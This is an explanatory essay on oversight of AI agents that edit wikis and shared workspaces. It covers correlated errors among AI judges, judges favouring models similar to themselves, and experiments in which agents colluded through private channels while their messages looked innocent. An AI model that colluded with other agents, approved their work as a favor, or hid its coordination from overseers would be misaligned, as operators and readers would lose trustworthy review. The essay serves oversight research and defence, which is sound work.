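Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses are common to all three, perhaps because they all trust the same unreliable website. All three miss those 100 edits and about one of the other 900, so about 10% of bad edits get through. Ten more reviewers with the same blind spot would catch none of the 100.

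AI reviewers share many of their mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This task resembles checking a claim against a source. All nine models gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

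Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. By this formula, adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number to 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

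Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings. But the pattern also appears in law, where answers are firmer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

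A wiki should therefore pay attention to a lone objection instead of letting the other reviewers outvote it, although this means more false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly flag 15% of good edits, and their errors are independent, 39% of good edits will get at least one flag.

Adding more models to a panel does little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were still worth only about two votes by Kohli's measure. Choosing the members carefully helped more. In panels of five or seven, the researchers replaced one or two of the most accurate models with lower-ranked ones that made different mistakes. The panels' effective size rose by 25% to 56% by a broader measure of diversity, and their accuracy improved slightly.

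### Better models and similar models

An agent's work may also get an easier review from a model that resembles it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

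Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and also that models from the same developer shared more errors. Both studies mostly used multiple-choice tests on models that are now old, and neither proves that greater capability causes the similarity. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge, so changing the technology may not remove them.

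Using reviewers from different developers is the obvious remedy, but the benefit seems to be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers make the same mistake. If each misses a share *p* of bad edits and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). Some invented values show how it works:

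| Each reviewer misses | Correlation | Both miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 44% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 10.4% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% |

Reducing the correlation from 0.4 to 0.3 helps by less than two percentage points. Gorbett and colleagues found an even smaller effect when they tested 15 models from five families by reading the models' internal activity. With one reading method, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

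In the last row of the table, two accurate models with very similar mistakes miss fewer bad edits than two weaker models whose mistakes vary more, which is a reason to use better reviewers. But the second accurate model is less likely than the second weaker one to catch what the first missed, so a wiki gains less by adding it.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that shared errors are hard to notice because judges that all make the same mistake don't disagree. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test that needs no answer key. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models say yes to both, they have certainly made the same mistake. A wiki could similarly ask models whether a source supports a sentence and whether it supports the opposite. But the test misses models that are consistently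 wrong.

People therefore need to check a random sample of the edits that the AI reviewers approve. If 3% of approved edits are bad, a careful check of 100 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A few volunteers can do this work, and they can find kinds of errors that all the models miss.

### When agents work together

The AI reviewers discussed so far share mistakes without coordinating, but agents may also cooperate in ways their operators don't want. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among groups of agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as two agents might if they followed different versions of a style rule. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in an edit war between two companies' agents. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example when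 an agent that should check another's edits approves them as a favor.

Hammond and colleagues argue that testing each agent separately can't rule out these failures, because a group may develop abilities or goals that no single member has. They also warn that accountability can become unclear. If one company's agent writes a false sentence, another's approves it and a third's copies it into ten articles, each operator can blame the other two.

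Newer experiments test whether agents collude when they get the chance. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents shared tasks, such as dividing up software repair tickets or arranging hospital transfers. The agents discussed their plans and then acted, and the researchers compared the group's result with what it would have achieved without collusion. Suppose a team normally scores 100, but scores 85 when two agents secretly agree to take the easy tickets. If the limit were a ten-point loss, this would count as collusion.

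In one experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without telling them to misuse it. Most of the 19 models tested showed some tendency to collude. Some agents planned to collude but then acted normally, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Other agents favored their partners in their actions even though their messages looked innocent. Someone who read only the messages would wrongly accuse some agents and overlook others, so the researchers recommend checking both messages and actions.

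These were small simulated tasks with a known score. Wikipedia has no score that drops by 15 points when agents collude, so an investigator can't easily tell a secret agreement from poor teamwork. The researchers also didn't measure whether the models knew they were being tested.

Wikipedia's editors can't easily apply the advice because they see the edits agents make to articles but not the messages agents send each other elsewhere. A company that runs all the agents in a workspace can read both the edits and the messages.

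### Where Wikipedia's conditions hold

Wikipedia's defenses rely on four conditions. The software logs every edit, editors can undo almost all of them, strangers can take part, and a delay rarely does much harm. The conditions hold only partly in other places where many agents share a workspace:

| Condition | Code repositories | Company systems |
|---|---|---|
| The system logs every action | Holds for changes to the code, but not always for what the program does when it runs | Holds in part, because an agent may use ten tools that keep separate logs or none |
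| People can undo almost every action | Holds until someone runs or installs the code | Holds for a draft or a calendar entry, but fails for payments, sent emails and leaks |
| Strangers can take part | Holds for open-source projects, but not for private code | Mostly fails, although agents still read strangers' emails and web pages |
| Delay does little harm | Holds for most new features, but not for urgent security repairs | Holds for a monthly report, but not for a hospital transfer |

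Code repositories are the closest match to Wikipedia. They keep every version, a developer can restore an old one, and many projects require somebody to approve a change before it takes effect. Developers can also run automated tests, which Wikipedia editors can't do with a paragraph about a treaty. A failing test is evidence that doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion, although agents may write bad tests too.

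Open-source projects also have Wikipedia's weaknesses. If strangers' agents submit changes faster than maintainers can read them, the backlog grows as it does on Wikipedia. Maintainers also can't easily tell whether five supporters of a change are five people. And restoring an old version of the code doesn't bring back customer files that the bad code has deleted.

The difference is greatest for actions that nobody can undo. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of bad actions an hour after they happen. On Wikipedia, editors can repair all of those, so only the other 10% remain. If the actions are instead payments of equal size by a company that recovers half the money it tries to get back, the company loses 55% of the total: the uncaught 10% and half of the other 90%. Faster detection would reduce that loss only if the reviewer caught the payments before the money left.

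Reverting a page doesn't remove a leaked secret, because the public history that makes vandalism easy to repair also preserves the secret for anyone who looks. If an agent posts a password, the company can make the leaked copy useless by changing the password, provided somebody notices in time, but it has no such remedy for a patient's medical history.

For such actions, companies need the equivalent of Wikipedia's edit filters and full protection, which stop a change before it happens. A company could let agents draft payments freely but hold any payment over $1,000 until a person approves it. It could also cap the agents' combined daily spending to limit losses from mistakes that every reviewer misses.

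But holding every change for approval would be a mistake. An agent that has to wait a day to fix a typo saves no time, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests a day may stop reading them. Wikipedia's practice of publishing first and repairing later works well for the drafts, notes and internal pages that make up much of office work.

### What a company can see, and who watches the company

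A company has one large advantage over a wiki because it can know which agents are its own. It can give each agent an account and an identifier, record its model and instructions, and refuse requests from anything else. Wikipedia has no trusted authority on identity, but a company is that authority inside its own systems. It can therefore tell which agents belong together and stop them all at once.

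These powers only help if the company uses them. OpenAI could stop its own agents, but they edited DseWiki for about four weeks before the edits first stopped. The advantage also shrinks when suppliers' and customers' agents work in the same system, since the company may know only which firm sent them. It could require those firms to name someone who can stop each agent at any hour, much as Wikipedia requires a bot to have an operator who answers questions.

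The disadvantage inside a company is that no independent public is watching. Anyone can read Wikipedia's page histories, including journalists, rival companies and people who dislike the article's subject. They look for different things, and none of them needs permission to report a problem. Outsiders could reconstruct what happened on DseWiki because its history was public. A company's reviewers may all be employees with the same manager or AI models from the same supplier, and an employee who finds an embarrassing failure may have reasons to keep quiet.

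The three reviewers in the example together missed about 101 of every 1,000 bad edits. A fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would reduce that to 100. A person without that blind spot would reduce it to about 71, even if they caught only 30% of what the three had missed.

A company can't publish its payroll or its customers' records to get this kind of help, but it can give outside auditors access to its agents' logs and let them choose which actions to check. The auditors should also be free to report serious failures to the people affected, since they aren't independent if the company controls what they check and whom they tell.
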